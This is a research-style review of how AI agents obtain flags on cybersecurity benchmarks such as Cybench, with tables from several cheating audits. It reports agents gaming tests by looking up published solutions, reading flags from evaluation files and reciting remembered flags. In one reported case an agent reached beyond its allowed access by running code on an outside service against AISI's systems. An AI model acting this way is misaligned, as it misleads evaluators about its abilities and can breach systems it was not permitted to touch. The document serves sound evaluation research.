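An agent passes a task when the scorer accepts its answer. It solves the task when it gets that answer by using the skill the task is meant to test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, express the difference as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with a shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 1 by copying a published answer and 0 when it can't reach that answer, G is 1. Suspicious behavior alone does not show that a score is inflated. An agent may, for example, read a hidden file that has no effect on its answer.

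Researchers may treat a captured flag as proof that a newly generated task is solvable, and they use the share of attempts that capture the flag to measure the task's difficulty. Both conclusions can be wrong if the flag can be captured through a shortcut.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which the agent could not reach its target. In one, it failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and stated the correct flag anyway. In the other, the challenge's server was unreachable, and the agent found the flag in a solution the organizers had published. Both setups were broken, so the flags did not prove that the tasks worked.

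Shortcuts can also make a good task look too easy. Suppose models capture a flag in 8 of 20 attempts but use a shortcut in 5 of those 8. The pass rate is 40%, but the models solved the task as intended in only 15% of attempts. A system that selects tasks by how often models fail them might reject this one.

Training data has the same weakness. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo's successful attempts became training examples because they had produced the flag, regardless of how they did so.

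### Dreadnode's audit of Cybench

The security company Dreadnode ran the larger of two recent tests of cheating on Cybench. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with access to web search on 23 medium-difficulty challenges. Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 records.

The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard ones told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, and the severe ones listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model checked every record for two kinds of cheating: searching the web for the solution and looking for the answer in the evaluation's own files and systems. A program then searched for signs the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

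| Instructions | Passes | Passes with cheating | Pass rate | Passes without cheating, as a share of runs | Runs with any attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

The standard row covers 21 models because one model ended most of its runs without doing anything. Under the baseline instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

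Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating and conclude that it inflated some scores fivefold. This probably overstates the effect, because a model that looks up a solution might have solved the challenge anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges under the baseline instructions, only 8 of them without cheating. When told to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20 with no sign of cheating. GPT-5.4, the model whose score was supposedly inflated fivefold, went from 2 legitimate solutions to 9.

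A fairer estimate compares models' scores when they are free to cheat with their legitimate solves when told not to. For the 21 models with results in both conditions, the baseline pass rate was 42.4% and the legitimate solve rate under the standard instructions was 36.0%, a gap of about 6 percentage points instead of 15. This estimate is still rough, because Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's result can change by about four challenges between runs by chance. Their audit also can't detect solutions memorized in training, so some of the apparently legitimate passes may not reflect skill.

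Counting every pass that involved cheating as a failure would therefore also be a mistake when measuring a new task's difficulty, because it would make the task look harder than it is for a model that could have solved it without cheating.

### Why earlier estimates were much lower

Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench records. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite the Meerkat study, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

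These percentages have different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the Meerkat figure and Dreadnode's 37.1% are both shares of successful runs, so those two are directly comparable. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's baseline figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), still about 50 times CAISI's.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to also counting failed attempts to cheat. That raises the share of runs with any cheating but does not affect the 37.1%. The setup probably matters more, because their agents had search tools and, in the baseline condition, no rule against looking up solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted any search that named the challenge or its contest, whereas the Meerkat study required evidence that the agent had found a solution. Some of the 78 passes may therefore have involved a search that did not help.

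The models had changed as well. CAISI used old records collected for other purposes. In those records, only o3 and GPT-5 successfully used solutions from the internet, four times in total. All the models tried to guess flags, but none succeeded. CAISI describes its figures as lower bounds.

Newer results from the UK fall between these extremes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating in cyber evaluations attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts, successful or not, between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them.

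One of AISI's cases is especially relevant to generated tasks because it involved a task that was mistakenly made impossible. The model was so persistent in seeking the answer that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. Broken tasks can therefore create security risks as well as distort an average, because an agent with no legitimate route to the flag may keep looking for another.

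Restricting what agents can reach seems more dependable than telling them not to cheat. Even under the severe instructions, eight models in Dreadnode's audit passed at least one challenge by cheating. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, agents tried to look up public material in 15 successful runs with restricted network access, and every lookup failed. But restricting network access doesn't help if the task itself reveals the answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents could work out correct flags from the benchmark's published code, and the scorer did not check how they had obtained them.

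### Where 1,056 flags came from

Milner and colleagues studied a wider range of challenges than Dreadnode did. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Their system, CTF-Abacus, lists each action an agent took and the response it got. It finds the step at which the flag first appeared, and a language model identifies the first step that actually attacked the target. If the attack came before the flag, the flag counts as the result of an executed attack.

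Two models from different companies judged every record. Security researchers then checked a sample of 92 records without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers' judgments matched 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had produced the flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that the record showed no such attack. People also examined all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

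| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the task | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked by other material in the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Reasoning can be a valid way to solve a challenge. An agent could decode Dynastic's message, for instance, without running any code. But Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks when they recalculated the models' scores, which lowered each score by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. If reasoned answers also count, the overall reduction is about 12 points instead of about 21.

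The stricter scores also changed the ranking of the models, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.60. With only six models, however, small differences in score can produce large changes in rank.

In Milner and colleagues' audit, exposed flags were far more common than remembered or looked-up ones. But in Dreadnode's audit, 161 of the 167 baseline runs with cheating involved web search. The agents' tools probably explain much of the difference. Dreadnode gave its agents web search, while D-CIPHER, the agent program that Milner and colleagues used, does not include it by default.

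A newly generated challenge has no published solution to find, so it should largely prevent the main kind of cheating in Dreadnode's audit. But it may still expose its flag by accident. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open. Automated setup could make such mistakes more likely, although neither audit tested that.

Some of the 151 exposed flags may not be faults. Many beginner challenges ask the player only to find and read something, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. InterCode, one of the four benchmarks, has many beginner challenges. But Cybench, a professional-level benchmark, had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%.

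Whether a flag is good evidence also depends on the model that captured it. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model passed, about a third had both supported and unsupported flags, even when reasoned answers counted as supported. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. So one legitimate solution shows that a challenge can work, but not that other models solved it legitimately.

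Checking automatically whether a flag came from a real attack is difficult. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that had produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those that came from real attacks. The same command may be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so a check has to consider the whole sequence of actions. A generator that produces hundreds of tasks would need thousands of such checks.

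### Live competitions

Another way to avoid published solutions is to test agents while a contest is still running. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, did this at five online competitions in 2025. Its system entered all the agents under one team account to avoid crowding the scoreboard. Each agent saw only its own progress, and the system submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest.

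Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two agent programs and up to three attempts per challenge. On average, the models solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 older ones from NYU CTF Bench. Contamination could explain this gap, or the live challenges could be harder. A rough rating of each contest's difficulty suggests that the two sets were comparable overall, but the researchers say they cannot separate the two effects.

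Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the older challenges. The number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 in 360 cases. The researchers see this as a sign of contamination, but the instruction to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge" might also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

The danger of published solutions was clearer when one of the agent programs had web search. Its success rate on the older challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the records contained 71 cases of cheating, mostly copied flags.

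The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, which is encouraging if the goal is only to compare models. But the percentages imply about 25, 22 and 18 solutions to live challenges, so a few lucky successes could have changed the order. All three models are also old now.

Live contests have an advantage over generated tasks because people write the challenges, and human competitors attempt them at the same time as the models. However, the challenges are no longer new once the contest ends, so researchers have to wait for another contest to repeat the test.

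### What published generators leave untested

Two reviews from 2025 list what a benchmark should show before anyone relies on its scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on whether tasks work. Its checklist covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the intended ability, whether the scorer recognizes success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's weaknesses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied it to ten benchmarks and found task problems in seven, scoring problems in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of customer service tasks.

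Cybench received full marks for its tasks and scoring, but none for preventing contamination or planning regular updates. It also had the largest share of unsupported flags in the study by Milner and colleagues. These results are compatible because the checklist assesses a benchmark's design, and evaluators may run the benchmark with different tools or a faulty setup.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed construct validity in 445 language model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About a third compared models with people (32.4%), a similar share compared them with results in a more realistic setting (31.2%), and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. The review recommends checking every item for quality and relevance, especially in automatically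 generated sets.

The published generators and task builders meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A working solution exists | BenchEvolver, EvoProbe and Evolve-CTF have reference solutions | CTF-Dojo's automatic checks did not run one |
| Success depends on the intended weakness | SeCodePLT, AutoBaxBuilder and CyberGym use paired checks | A flag from EvoProbe or Evolve-CTF does not show which weakness the agent used |
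| Someone has checked every generated item | People reviewed the tasks kept by EvoProbe, Vul-Evol and LiveCodeBench-Plus | Researchers report manually reviewing 6 of AutoBaxBench's 40 scenarios |
| Models have not seen the tasks | AutoBaxBuilder can write new ones, and CyberGym compares older and newer vulnerabilities | Published tasks can enter training data, as AutoBaxBench did |
| Scores compare models with human solvers | Cybench's original challenges have solving times from contests | Generated tasks have mainly had human reviewers |
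| Scores predict success on real software | Two models' CyberGym scores matched their order in a search for unknown flaws | Artificial tasks lack a similar comparison with many models |

Human reviewers and human solvers provide different evidence. A reviewer who has the solution can confirm that it works but may misjudge how hard it is to find. BenchEvolver's experts estimated the difficulty of its problems, and those estimates are useful, but they don't show how many programmers would solve the problems or how long they would take. Contest solve times for a Cybench challenge are also no longer a reliable guide to its difficulty once Evolve-CTF has obfuscated its code.

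Success on real software is a harder requirement because a general improvement in ability can look like evidence of a specific skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes convergent validity (tests of the same ability give related results) from discriminant validity (a test separates that ability from others). AutoBaxBuilder has some evidence of convergent validity, since its tests and the experts' tests ranked models similarly. But a model that is better at programming in general will also produce more working applications, so similar rankings do not show that the tests isolate security skill.
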